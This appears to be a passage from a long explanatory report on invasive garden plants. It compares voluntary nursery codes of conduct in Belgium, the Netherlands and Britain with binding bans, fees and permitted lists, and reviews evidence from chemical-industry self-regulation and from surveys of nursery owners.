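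Partners have to warn customers about these 29 plants, but the code lets them choose how. They can print a symbol in the catalogue, put the list on a website, hand out a leaflet or program the till to add a message to the receipt, which customers see only after they have bought the plant. The warning also does not automatically extend to cultivars, whereas the consensus list covers every cultivar of the plants on it. This is a large gap, because gardeners mostly buy shrubs such as cherry laurel and butterfly bush as named cultivars.

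Even some of the plants that the trade agreed to give up were ones it expected to lose anyway. The federal government was already preparing a decree against importing certain invasive plants, and it covered seven of the eight aquatic species on the consensus list. Halford and colleagues presented this as a selling point, saying that future laws would affect businesses less if they joined.

### What unanimity does to a list

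When every party has a veto, a list can contain only the plants that all of them are willing to give up, so adding another party can shorten the list but can't lengthen it. The scientists' ranking of plants by harm therefore served as a list of candidates, from which the growers removed any they could not afford to stop selling.

Majority voting would not have helped much, because a grower who was outvoted on cherry laurel could have declined to sign, or signed and later resigned. The same goes for revisions. The code allows new lists every three years, but each partner must approve the new version before continuing. As long as businesses are free to leave, the list has to be one they will accept.

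The organisers had thought of a way round this. In mid-2011 EPPO described a code with three levels of commitment, in which a business could give up the plants on the consensus list, those plants plus every black-listed species, or all 57 plants. Nurseries willing to do more could then have said so and been recognised for it without the consent of the rest. The code published that September has only the lowest level. Leaving out a second level was probably a mistake, since its only disadvantage for reluctant growers would have been an unflattering comparison with nurseries that did more.

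The main argument for the short list is that it may do more good, if nurseries honour it, than a long list they ignore. Australia's list of 52 species supports this. So does the black list, which covers about 70% of the worst invaders and is therefore hardly a token measure, even if the plants on it are cheap.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on sales. As an invented example, suppose nurseries sell 1,000 plants a year of a minor invader and 100,000 cherry laurels. If businesses with 90% of the minor plant's sales stop selling it, 900 fewer go into gardens each year. If cherry laurel were on the list and businesses with only 5% of its sales complied, 5,000 fewer would go into gardens. A list that most businesses follow could therefore reduce propagule pressure by less than one that most ignore, if the plants on the second list sell in much larger numbers.

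The number sold matters less for water plants, because many regrow from fragments and one emptied aquarium can start an infestation. The Council of Europe edition quotes estimates for Britain of £250,000 to £300,000 a year to treat floating pennywort with herbicide, and about £3 million to control New Zealand pigmyweed adequately. Withdrawing plants like these is worthwhile even if few people buy them. The defence of the short list is therefore fairly good for pond plants but weak for hedging and flowering shrubs, where gardeners plant the same species by the thousand.

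The logo could also mislead customers. A customer who sees a poster about invasive plants in a garden centre may reasonably assume that the centre doesn't sell any.

A few years later, the EU adopted a binding list over which growers had no veto. AVBS, a Belgian growers' association that had approved the 2011 code, joined other European bodies in objecting to it. Poppe (2017), in *Sector bezorgd over uitbreiding Europese lijst invasieve planten*, wrote on behalf of AVBS that the EU had added nine plants to the original 14 while hardly considering the social and economic effects. Those effects had been decisive in the Belgian negotiations.

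### The Dutch agreement on water plants

The Dutch code was narrower, covering only aquatic plants, but still took three years of talks. EPPO's *A New Code of conduct on aquatic plants in the Netherlands* (2010) describes its signing in February 2010 at Leiden's botanic garden. The signatories included the agriculture ministry, associations of importers, growers, retailers and garden centres, several individual firms, and the union of the country's 26 water boards, the public bodies that have to clear choked ditches and canals.

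The most interesting difference from Belgium, where the round tables brought together people who grow, sell or use ornamental plants, is that the Dutch agreement included the water boards, which pay for the damage. The list was still short. Signatories agreed to stop selling six species from January 2011, one of which, floating pennywort, was already illegal. They could sell another seven, including water hyacinth and water lettuce, with advice on use and disposal.

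The government's Plant Protection Service was to monitor compliance with the Dutch code closely. Neither the St. Louis nor the Belgian code had an outside checker with the expertise to recognise the plants. The notice includes no penalty for signatories caught breaking the code.

The three voluntary schemes in this corner of Europe treated the same water plants quite differently:

| Plant | Picardy charter | Netherlands, 2010 | Belgium, 2011 |
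|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand pigmyweed (*Crassula helmsii*) | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Floating pennywort (*Hydrocotyle ranunculoides*) | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Parrot's feather (*Myriophyllum aquaticum*) | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Water fern (*Azolla filiculoides*) | withdrawn | sold with advice | sold with advice |
| Brazilian waterweed (*Egeria densa*) | sold with a label | sold with advice | withdrawn |
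| Curly waterweed (*Lagarosiphon major*) | sold with a label | not listed | withdrawn |

The climates are similar, so ecology can't explain all of this. Some of it probably reflects what each group of sellers had in stock and was willing to stop selling. A shop that wanted Brazilian waterweed could easily order it from across the border.

The Dutch treated their list as unfinished. EPPO's *Update on the Code of conduct on invasive alien aquatic plants* (2013) describes the code as something to be "constantly renegotiated" as new plants enter the trade. Assessors had just used the Belgian forum's method to score three such plants, including curly waterweed, and the results went to the nursery industry as a basis for discussion.

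### Britain's code without a list

British officials avoided having to agree on a plant list by producing a code without one. Defra, the environment ministry, drew up the *Horticultural code of practice* (2005) with trade bodies, conservation charities and the Royal Horticultural Society. The code predates the European one and applies to everyone who uses plants, from landscape designers to home gardeners. It has no signatories.

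Under the 2005 code, retailers should avoid selling plants known to be invasive that already threaten native wildlife. Those who still sell them should at least name them correctly, indicate how fast they grow and warn of the danger if they escape. The code refers readers to the websites of four organisations for the names of plants not to stock. One of the four, the Royal Horticultural Society, kept seven species out of its own plant centres and had banned exhibitors from selling or showing them since 2004.

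A code like this is nearly impossible to violate, because a garden centre selling *Rhododendron ponticum* could justify the sale by citing the label or whichever of the four lists omitted the plant. The only arrangement for monitoring is an email address for suggestions and for news of how the code was working.

Defra's *Horticultural Code of Practice* (2011) is a shorter version for England and Wales, issued after Parliament gave ministers the power to publish such codes. Ignoring the code is not an offence and creates no civil liability. But if someone is prosecuted for planting a prohibited species in the wild, the court must take any relevant part of the code into account, and a failure to follow it may count against the defendant.

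This would matter to a contractor who planted pigmyweed in a lake, but much less to a shop, because selling a plant for a garden pond is not the same as planting it in the wild. On sales, the revised text still uses the words "avoid selling" and has no list. It does include a reminder to retailers that ministers could ban the sale of particular plants, which they later did.

### Which codes are still in use

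It is unclear whether anyone still applies the Dutch agreement or the British code of 2011. Malta's environment regulator, ERA, still publishes an abridged version of the European code, adapted to the islands, as its *Code of conduct*.

France has a newer national code, VALHOR's *Code de conduite* (2023), which sets out seven commitments for professionals. A committee from across the French trade, from seed firms to florists and landscapers, wrote it for VALHOR, the industry's joint trade body. The EU updated its binding list in July 2025, and in January 2026 VALHOR (2026) published a guide to the plants that the law restricts. French nurseries therefore work with both a voluntary code and a legal list.

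Belgium has replaced its code with a new one. Arnaud Jacobs of the national scientific secretariat on invasive species presented it in March 2024 as the next step after AlterIAS and regulation, in slides published as Jacobs, François and Jullien's *Plantes exotiques envahissantes et filières du végétal* (2024). The ornamental sector signed it in Brussels in June 2026, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Pet and ornamental horticulture sectors take action against invasive species* (2026). Like the old code, it is voluntary and has two tiers. Businesses will no longer sell the invasive plants in the first tier or plant them in public areas, and they will sell those in the second with labels and advice. EU law now covers some of the plants that the 2011 negotiators found easy to give up, so the new code will add most if its first tier includes some of the big sellers they left out.

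## The case for binding rules, alone or combined with codes

The Belgian negotiators could not put cherry laurel on their consensus list, because growers who disliked the list were free to stay out. Critics of voluntary codes see problems beyond the choice of plants. Twenty researchers led by the ecologist Philip Hulme of Lincoln University in New Zealand compared four ways of keeping invasive plants out of gardens: import restrictions, sales bans, codes of conduct and consumer education. They concluded that none of the four is enough alone, and that current codes give nurseries little reason to join. They would keep the codes, but only with compliance checks and with risk assessments that government and the trade have agreed to fund.

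### What customers can see

A voluntary code carries no fines, so a nursery that breaks it risks only its reputation. Hulme and colleagues argue that this risk will matter to nurseries only if customers and suppliers can tell who takes part, and if somebody checks fairly often that participants keep their promises and publishes the results. They report that no code for the nursery trade has ever included such monitoring and disclosure.

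The Dutch agreement on water plants made the government's Plant Protection Service responsible for monitoring compliance, but this would help customers only if the service published its findings for each shop. In Canada, the Invasive Species Council of British Columbia's *PlantWise Recognized Retailer Program* publicly recognises garden centres that take part, so customers can at least find them. The council describes the scheme as education and support for the trade, which falls short of inspection.

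Supporters of self-regulation can reply that audits would be easy to add. An auditor would only have to check the plants in a garden centre against a list, which is much simpler than measuring factory emissions. The lack of audits is a good reason to improve the codes, but it does not show that a law is necessary.

### The free-rider problem

Competition between nurseries is harder to fix. The general problem, according to *Economics of invasive species policy and management*, is that private decision-makers count their own costs and benefits but less often consider future spread across the landscape. A nursery profits from selling barberry, while a park or farmer elsewhere pays to dig it out.

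Businesses sometimes restrain themselves when they share a reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), give the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products in the United States, including those of firms with clean spinach. They also cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled a car than the recalling firm did. But a shared reputation gives each firm a much weaker reason to behave well than it gives the trade as a whole.

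Suppose, as an invented example, that a town has two nurseries, A and B. Each sells 100 barberries a year at a profit of £10 a plant. If only one of them drops barberry, 60 of its 100 barberry customers buy a harmless substitute there, at the same profit, and the other 40 go to the rival. If both drop it, 90 of each nursery's customers take the substitute and 10 buy nothing. Barberry also gives nurseries a bad name, which costs each of them £1.50 for every barberry that either one sells. Their annual profits are then:

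| | B sells barberry | B drops barberry |
|---|---|---|
| A sells barberry | A £700, B £700 | A £1,190, B £390 |
| A drops barberry | A £390, B £1,190 | A £900, B £900 |

Both nurseries earn more if neither sells barberry than if both do. But A earns more by selling it, whatever B does: £700 rather than £390 if B is selling, and £1,190 rather than £900 if B has stopped. B is in the same position, so both go on selling. Signing a code does not change these figures unless somebody notices a breach, but a ban can. If selling barberry meant a one-in-three chance of a £1,000 fine, the expected fine would be about £333, and each nursery would do better by stopping, whatever the other did.

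Supporters of self-regulation reply that good substitutes keep customers from leaving. In the example, if at least 87 of A's 100 customers took the substitute, A would earn more by dropping barberry even while B kept selling it. The Washington pilot suggests that share is optimistic for popular plants, since only 62% of customers there accepted the alternative. The share is probably higher for a pond plant that few people request by name, which fits the kinds of plants Belgian growers were willing to give up.

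About a third of the American nursery owners in the 2000 survey would stop selling invasive plants only if their competitors did. A ban that everyone obeyed would also satisfy these owners.

Perrings (2001), in *The economics of biological invasions*, describes the control of invasive species as a "weakest link" public good, meaning that everyone's protection depends on whoever does least. If nine nurseries refuse to sell a new pond weed and a tenth sells it, the weed may still reach the river. This is a strong argument for a binding rule when a plant is new to a region. The argument is weaker for a shrub that already grows in thousands of gardens, because each nursery that stops selling it slightly reduces propagule pressure even if others continue.

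### Who pays to test a new plant

Under the St. Louis code, a nursery assesses any plant new to North America before marketing it. Hulme and colleagues point out that an importer has little reason to pay for this, because competitors can sell the plant too once it has passed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessment costs £10,000 and a new shrub will earn £15,000 in all. An importer with no competitors would make £5,000. If two rivals also sell the shrub and the three share the market equally, the importer that paid for the assessment loses £5,000 and each rival gains £5,000, so every importer does best to wait for somebody else to pay.

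The argument does not apply to an importer with exclusive rights to a plant. Breeders can often obtain such rights over a new cultivar, and could then recover the cost of an assessment through the plant's price. Importers usually cannot get them for a wild species, which any rival may collect or buy elsewhere. The trade could instead share the cost through a levy, but the total would be large because a useful code needs assessments of many hundreds of species. Hulme and colleagues note that the industry can resist such costs. The argument for sharing the cost is sound, but it does not settle whether nurseries or taxpayers should pay.

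### Evidence from the chemical industry

Economists have tested claims about self-regulation by studying Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical manufacturers' association began in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

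Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste and releases but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

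King and Lenox compared the emissions of Responsible Care members and non-members up to 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. The firms that joined at the start were dirtier than others in their sectors. They improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but firms outside the programme accounted for the faster pace after 1990. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew outside attention to firms that had not joined.

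Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two dangers besides free riding: adverse selection, in which poor performers join to look like good ones, and moral hazard, in which a firm takes credit for joining without doing the work. A nursery code that requires little more than filling in a form is exposed to both.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because a heavily polluting firm might join precisely because it needs help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, addresses this by looking at pressures on other plants owned by the same company. If local politics force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Across the 2,735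 plants studied between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several estimates, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched member plants with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that was worth $180 million a year in avoided losses. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly count this as a success, which the programme achieved before outside certification began.

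A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the firm's own factory and injures its own workers, so the firm gains by following good advice on preventing one, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Invasive plants are more like emissions, because the damage appears years later on somebody else's land and is hard to trace to a particular nursery.

Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after Bhopal, but less once the programme was under way. Fishermen who share a fishery have to protect the fish, but King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

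Nurseries may not feel even that much pressure. Jennifer Nash reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations. She found that the codes had emerged only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, and few people see garden centres that way.

The chemical industry later tried the remedy that Hulme and colleagues recommend. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring about outside verification and a system for disciplining firms. He also cites later work in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* cites the audits as evidence that the public need not rely on the industry's word.

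The audits seem to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. The association's head, Chris Jahn, told 3E, a chemical safety company, that 2023 was its members' safest year, with a recordable injury rate of 0.64, down from 0.74. This does not show how much the programme contributed, because there is no comparison with non-members.

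These findings count against the view that the nursery codes lack only audits. Audits would probably do more for nurseries than for chemical companies, though, provided that the code names the species it covers. The chemical industry's auditors were confirming that firms had adopted the required practices, and the original codes had never set a limit on pollution. An auditor in a garden centre could check the result directly by seeing whether barberry is on sale.

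King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, who competed little with one another, and it could call on the federal nuclear regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This is a single case, but it supports combining a code with a law. Nurseries are numerous and compete for the same customers, and no regulator with comparable power backed their codes.

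### Permitted lists and prohibited lists

A government can regulate plant imports with a prohibited list or a permitted list. A prohibited list bans imports of the plants on it and allows all others. Under a permitted list, anyone may import the listed plants, but any other plant must first pass a weed risk assessment. Hulme and colleagues compare prohibited lists to treating plants as innocent until proven guilty, and permitted lists to the reverse. European countries often favour prohibited lists, while Australia and New Zealand use permitted lists.

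The choice between a prohibited list and a permitted list matters most for plants that nobody has studied. Under a prohibited list, an unstudied shrub can go on sale, and it may be growing in the woods before officials have enough evidence to ban it. A permitted list keeps it out until somebody assesses it. Hulme and colleagues think permitted lists generally work better, because the number of ornamental species, the cost of assessment and disagreements about criteria leave prohibited lists incomplete. CAST (2024), an American review of ways to prevent plant invasions, reports that deliberate introduction is the main pathway for new invasive plants. If that is right, import rules can also address most of the problem.

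Permitted lists make gardeners wait for harmless plants as well as harmful ones. If the American estimate is right that no more than 1% of imported ornamentals become invasive, at least 99 of every 100 plants held at the border would have caused no trouble. About a fifth of assessed species receive no clear verdict, and Hulme and colleagues would keep those out too.

Importers can evade both kinds of list by ordering online or mislabelling plants. New Zealand screens every arriving traveller, shipping container and item of mail, but most countries do not. The British Ecological Society's *New policies needed to stop invasive plants jumping the garden fence* (2017) warns that growers may also import plants illegally if they consider the official procedure too expensive.

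Import rules come too late for a plant like barberry that is already on sale. Governments then have to consider a sales ban, which the trade can also influence. In 2007 the British government consulted on banning 15 plants, but its 2013 ban covered only five. The trade had questioned the point of banning species that were already widespread. The Ornamental Aquatic Trade Association also kept three plants worth over $4 million in annual sales off the list, and said it had "campaigned long and hard" to keep the list short.

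This weakens the case for binding rules, because economic value influenced which plants went on the British list, as it had in Belgium. Hulme and colleagues note that surveys that find nurseries in favour of existing bans can hide this influence, because researchers usually conduct them after the lobbying is over. But once a law passes, a growers' association that opposed it cannot withdraw its members, as it could from a voluntary code. The British ban made it illegal for anyone to sell the five listed plants, although enforcing the ban is a separate problem.

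### The gap between New Zealand and Australia

Australia and New Zealand both require an assessment for plants not on their permitted lists. The industry pays for the assessment in New Zealand, and the government pays in Australia. According to Hulme and colleagues, New Zealand has approved fewer than 100 plant species for cultivation since the late 1990s, while Australia has let in more than 1,500. Their sources date from 2017 for New Zealand and 2008 for Australia, so the actual gap may be wider. Hulme and colleagues take the contrast to suggest that charging the industry can stop it from importing new plants.

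This is what the free-rider argument would predict, but the two countries differ in other ways. Australia has about five times as many people, so an importer there can spread the cost of bringing in a plant over more customers. Size alone probably can't explain the gap, since a fifth of 1,500 is still 300. But Australia also has a wider range of climates, from the tropics to the snow line, so importers can find a use for more species. The Australian total may also include crops, pasture grasses and timber trees as well as garden plants.

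The starting lists also matter, because if Australia began with a narrower list of permitted plants, more species would have needed approval later, including some already familiar in gardens. New Zealand's assessors may also ask for more evidence or reject more applications. To separate these effects from that of the fee, researchers would need to know how many importers applied in each country and how many the authorities turned down. A country that changed who paid while keeping the same assessment would provide a better test. Until then, the fee is a plausible explanation for part of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

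Fewer imports also do not mean proportionately fewer invasions. At the American rate of 0.1% to 1%, 1,500 unscreened species would include anywhere from one or two invaders to 15. Australia's screening should have caught some of those. If the fee explains most of the gap, it has kept well over a thousand harmless plants out of New Zealand to exclude a handful of harmful ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of those were as expensive to control as *Rhododendron ponticum*, but the fee is a crude way to choose plants.

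Hulme and colleagues would prefer government and industry to agree on how to fund the assessments. They expect governments to offer support only if there are compulsory rules or codes that are widely supported and verifiable. Nurseries would get help paying for the assessments but, in effect, could no longer ignore the results.

### Fees, taxes and bonds

Economists have proposed making nurseries pay for the risk they create. Sarah Reichard, who had spent years promoting voluntary screening, worked on this idea with the economist Edward Barbier. In a conference abstract, Barbier, Gwatipedza and colleagues (2009) argue that the best number of nurseries for the industry differs from the best number for society, because owners do not account for the risk of invasion.

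*The North American horticultural industry and the risk of plant invasion* (Barbier, Gwatipedza and colleagues, 2011) simulates a tax that would cover the expected cost of an invasion. The simulation uses nursery profits estimated from American and Canadian data and a statistical analysis of the traits of exotic plants introduced to North America. Where sales of the exotic plant make up a large share of profits, the annual fee is high and discourages the industry from expanding. *Implementing Policies to Control Invasive Plant Species* (Barbier, Knowler and colleagues, 2013) proposes collecting the money as an annual licence fee and spending it on research, screening, education and the eradication of earlier invaders.

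A licence fee would deal with the importers' problem, because every nursery would contribute to the cost of screening. It would do much less about plants already on sale. A nursery that has paid a flat fee earns as much from each barberry as it did before, so it has no more reason to sell something else. A tax on each invasive plant would give it a reason, but Hulme and colleagues doubt that either an environmental tax or an industry agreement on minimum prices is viable.

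Collecting a fee is at least practical. Oregon licenses its nurseries, and Digger, a trade magazine in the state, reports that there were 2,881 licence holders in June 2024, with combined sales or purchases of $1.4 billion. More than half paid only the minimum fee. The fees help fund services that include ten nursery inspectors, who could presumably look for banned plants during their inspections.

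In a thesis on economic instruments for invasive species, Baroni also considers performance bonds and liability insurance. An importer would deposit a bond before selling a new plant and get the money back if the plant stayed harmless for an agreed period. An insurer would charge more for riskier plants, which would give importers a reason to choose safer ones. Both ideas suit fast-growing pond weeds better than shrubs. Few nurseries could leave a deposit untouched for the century or so that barberry took to become a recognised problem, and an insurer would have almost no basis for setting the premium.

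### Labels and what buyers will pay

Hulme and colleagues propose a traffic-light system for plants that are already on sale. Plants that pass a risk assessment would carry a green label. Those with an uncertain result would carry an amber label, and officials would monitor them for signs of establishment in the wild. A plant that failed would face a legal ban and an eradication campaign if it was not yet widespread. If it was widespread, nurseries would withdraw it voluntarily, and any nursery still selling it would label it red.

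The reasoning is that a sales ban achieves little once a plant is widespread. But this leaves voluntary action to deal with the plants it suits least. Widespread garden plants are often popular, and growers in Belgium refused to give up any plant of high economic importance. A lot would therefore depend on the red label.

Economists have studied such labels in experimental auctions, where participants bid for real plants with and without the information. The difference between the bids measures what the label is worth to them. Because bidders may have to pay what they offer, their bids are better evidence than a survey in which gardeners say they would avoid invasive plants. Hulme and colleagues cite one such study, published by Chengyan Yue and two co-authors in 2011, as evidence that buyers may switch between native and alien plants if the price difference is large enough. A red label may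 therefore not deter buyers from a plant that is much cheaper than the alternative.

Labels are also harder to make effective in shops than in auctions, because a bidder is handed the information, whereas a shopper may be looking at the flowers. Even with nurseries promoting alternatives, nearly a quarter of the customers in the Washington pilot bought the invasive plant they had asked for. If red labels do deter buyers, a nursery that uses them will lose customers to one that does not, which is the free-rider problem again. The labels would probably have to be compulsory, at least for the plants that matter most.

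Assessors can screen a variety for a green label if it breeds true, but some supposedly harmless cultivars can revert to an invasive form.

### New Zealand's National Pest Plant Accord

New Zealand also turns a negotiated list into law. Under the National Pest Plant Accord, which began in 2001, the nursery trade's association, regional councils and government departments decide together which plants to list. Listed plants are unwanted organisms under the Biosecurity Act of 1993, so nobody may sell, propagate or distribute them anywhere in the country.

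The trade therefore contributes its knowledge of plants and substitutes, as it did in Belgium, but the resulting rules also bind nurseries that took no part. An owner who would stop selling a plant only if competitors did too can support listing it without fear of losing customers to them. In the invented example, both nurseries would go from £700 to £900 under the accord.

A ban would not remove every conflict between the trade and the public. The two nurseries gain from a ban only because barberry damages their reputation. Without that damage, each would earn £1,000 if both sold barberry and £900 if neither did, so they would have good reason to oppose the ban together. To list an invasive plant that does not harm its sellers' reputation, a government must be willing to overrule the trade.

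## Do nurseries know and follow the codes?

A voluntary code has no effect until nursery owners learn of it, accept it and change what they sell. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking sellers, which is a reasonable way to measure awareness of a code but a poor way to measure compliance.

### The Bay Area telephone survey

Burt and colleagues carried out the most detailed American survey, in the nine counties around San Francisco Bay in March 2005. They compiled a list of more than 400 nurseries from online directories, leaving out specialists such as rose growers, and called them in random order until they had at least 50 interviews. They tried 207 businesses and dropped 85 that had closed, had a wrong number, did not answer, did not speak English or turned out to be specialists. At another 48 they could not reach an owner, manager or plant buyer. Of the 74 people they reached, 54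 took part, a response rate of 73%.

The 54 nurseries make up only 44% of the 122 that met the criteria, and the busiest owners were probably the hardest to reach. But the callers did not reveal the subject beforehand, so owners who cared about invasive plants had no special reason to accept. Before mentioning any code, the callers also asked what each nursery did.

Only 7% of respondents, or about four people, had heard of the St. Louis codes. Burt and colleagues had expected greater awareness because the region had a reputation for environmental activism and dozens of organisations had endorsed the codes. The Nature Conservancy had not yet started its sign-up scheme, so the survey measured the reach of publicity more than the success of recruitment. Much of that publicity went through trade associations, and only about half of the respondents belonged to one.

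The respondents did know about the underlying problem. All of them had heard the term "invasive species", 93% agreed that invasive plants were an important environmental concern, and 81% agreed that nurseries sold plants that were invasive or might become so. Burt and colleagues also turned the nursery code into seven measures and asked respondents whether they had taken each one or would do so:

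| Measure | Have done it | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage customers to use non-invasive plants | 69% | 20% |
| Phase out plants that the trade and experts judge invasive | 39% | 46% |
| Evaluate plants for likely invasiveness | 35% | 31% |
| Work with experts to identify invasive plants | 35% | 41% |
| Monitor plants for signs of invasiveness | 31% | 30% |
| Work with experts to find alternatives | 26% | 56% |
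| Try to breed alternatives | 0% | 6% |

Respondents had taken an average of 2.4 of the seven measures; 57% reported at least two, but only 39% reported three or more. However, 78% said they had taken or would take most of the measures.

Almost nobody had heard of the St. Louis codes, so the codes can't explain these answers. Many nurseries were already doing some of what the codes recommend, or believed they were, so counting their answers as uptake would overstate the codes' effect.

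Talking to customers, the most popular measure, is also one of the cheapest and one of the hardest to verify. The phase-out measure did not list specific plants, so an owner who had stopped selling only one invasive plant could truthfully say yes, and the callers did not check anyone's stock.

### Which nurseries did more

Burt and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was the number of measures that a nursery reported taking. Three factors predicted a higher number:

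- awareness, meaning how strongly the respondent agreed that invasive plants harm native species and are an important concern;
- involvement in trade associations, with points for having heard of each of five associations, joining it, reading its literature and attending its meetings;
- growing at least some of the nursery's own plants.

The result for growers may partly reflect the choice of measures, since monitoring plants is easier for a business that raises them. The model explained 27% of the variation between nurseries. It can't show whether concern or checking came first, because checking plants for invasiveness may make an owner more concerned.

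Respondents who thought the trade was responsible for introducing invasive plants and preventing their spread did not report doing detectably more than other respondents. This casts doubt on campaigns that concentrate on persuading nurseries that they are to blame.

Retail nurseries also reported no more measures than wholesalers. If a green image were a strong motive, retailers should have done more, because they deal with the public. But the sample included only about 11 purely wholesale businesses, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

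Burt and colleagues ran the same analysis on willingness, counting measures that respondents either had taken or would take, and found no significant predictors. One likely reason is that owners can say "I would" without doing anything, so committed and indifferent owners give much the same answer.

Respondents also chose from lists of incentives and obstacles. The most common incentives were concern for the environment (91%), a green business image (75%) and consumer demand (70%), and the least common was preventing government regulation (42%). The most common obstacle was lack of information (66%), followed by limited staff (60%) and lack of time (58%). Fewer respondents said the measures were too expensive (38%) or cited a lack of interest (19%).

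The order of these answers may partly reflect how owners wanted to appear, since a nursery owner talking to a university researcher may prefer to mention the environment rather than the fear of a new law. The answers about competitors also seem inconsistent. Just over half (53%) said it would encourage them if other nurseries were taking the measures, but only 11% called other nurseries' inaction an obstacle. Owners may be reluctant to admit that they are waiting for others to act first.

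The shortage of information is probably real, and it is the easiest of these obstacles to remove. Respondents knew that invasive plants were a problem but seemed to lack details about particular species and what to do about them. Burt and colleagues suggested adding invasiveness ratings to the *Sunset Western Garden Book*, which 72% of the respondents who wrote their own plant labels used as a reference. The ratings would also reach nurseries that don't belong to the trade associations.

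### Belgium before and after its code

Belgium's AlterIAS project ran a large information campaign and surveyed growers, parks managers, landscapers and gardeners before and after it. *Socio-economic survey on invasive ornamental plants in Belgium* (Halford, Heemers and colleagues, 2011) covers the first survey, which collected 634 responses between February and September 2010. The second, in 2013, collected 641. *The Code of Conduct on Invasive Alien Plants in Belgium* (Halford, 2013) reports that the share of nurserymen who said they had heard of a code rose from 10% to 56% between the two surveys. The share rose from 13% to 73% among managers of public green spaces, from 15% to 69% among landscape architects and garden contractors, and from 7% to 24% among amateur gardeners.

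The seven respondents out of 69 (10%) who said yes in 2010 cannot have read the Belgian code, which Halford and colleagues did not announce until 19 September 2011. The first survey asked about codes of conduct on invasive plants and horticulture in general, although Halford's slide on the results words the question as being about "the Code". Some of the seven may have known of the European code of 2008 or the Dutch agreement on water plants, signed in the month the survey began. Others may have been thinking of an unrelated code of good practice, or may have said yes to avoid seeming ignorant. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

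The baseline still gives a rough measure of how many people say yes when there is no national code to know about. Overclaiming at a rate of 10% would hardly change the Belgian result. If a tenth of the nurserymen who had never heard of the Belgian code claimed that they had, true awareness in 2013 would have been about 51% rather than 56%, since a tenth of the other 49% adds about 5 points.

In California, the 7% who claimed to know the St. Louis codes was no higher than the Belgian baseline, so real awareness there may have been close to zero. The comparison is loose, because the American question named a particular code and both figures depend on a few people's answers.

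A more serious problem with the 56% is who replied. In 2010 the project sent questionnaires to 665 members of the growers' federations and got 114 back, or 17%. It then left 45 of the 114 out of the questions on attitudes and codes because they knew too little about invasive plants. Low response rates are common in this research. Coats, Stack and Rumpho received replies from 19% of the 980 businesses they wrote to for *Maine Nursery and Landscape Industry Perspectives on Invasive Plant Issues*.

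Suppose, to use invented figures, that only a third of Belgian nurserymen had heard of the code by 2013, but that 25% of that third answered the survey, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 56% of the replies would come from nurserymen who had heard of it. Growers who had signed the code had an obvious reason to be more willing to answer.

Respondents can't bluff as easily on questions that test their knowledge. The share of nurserymen with a correct idea of invasive plants, judged by whether they could give parts of the definition, a real example and an impact, rose from 60% to 80%. Up2Europe's *Increase awareness to curb horticultural introductions of invasive plants in Belgium*, a summary of the project, adds that respondents correctly named 28 invasive species in 2013, up from 17 in 2010. Together with the jump in awareness, these results suggest that the campaign probably reached a good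 part of the trade, though they could also reflect who chose to reply.

### From willingness to signatures

In 2010, 61% of the 69 nurserymen said they would accept a code of conduct. Most would inform customers about the risks (81%) and use non-invasive alternatives (77%), but only 54% would stop selling invasive plants, and they often added that it depended on the species. Nearly a third thought that withdrawing such plants threatened their business, a worry much more common in Flanders (18 of 40) than in Wallonia (4 of 29).

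Among the nurserymen, 54% wanted legislation and the same share were willing to stop selling the plants voluntarily, so supporting a voluntary code did not mean opposing a law.

By October 2013 the code had 975 partners, but only 236 of them were nurserymen. Another 442 were amateur gardeners, who can stop planting invasive species but have no stock to withdraw. The rest included 148 municipalities and provinces. Recruitment was uneven. The number of professional partners rose from 118 to 368 between two successive counts. According to Up2Europe, the code had 1,027 partners by the end of the project, including 243 nurserymen.

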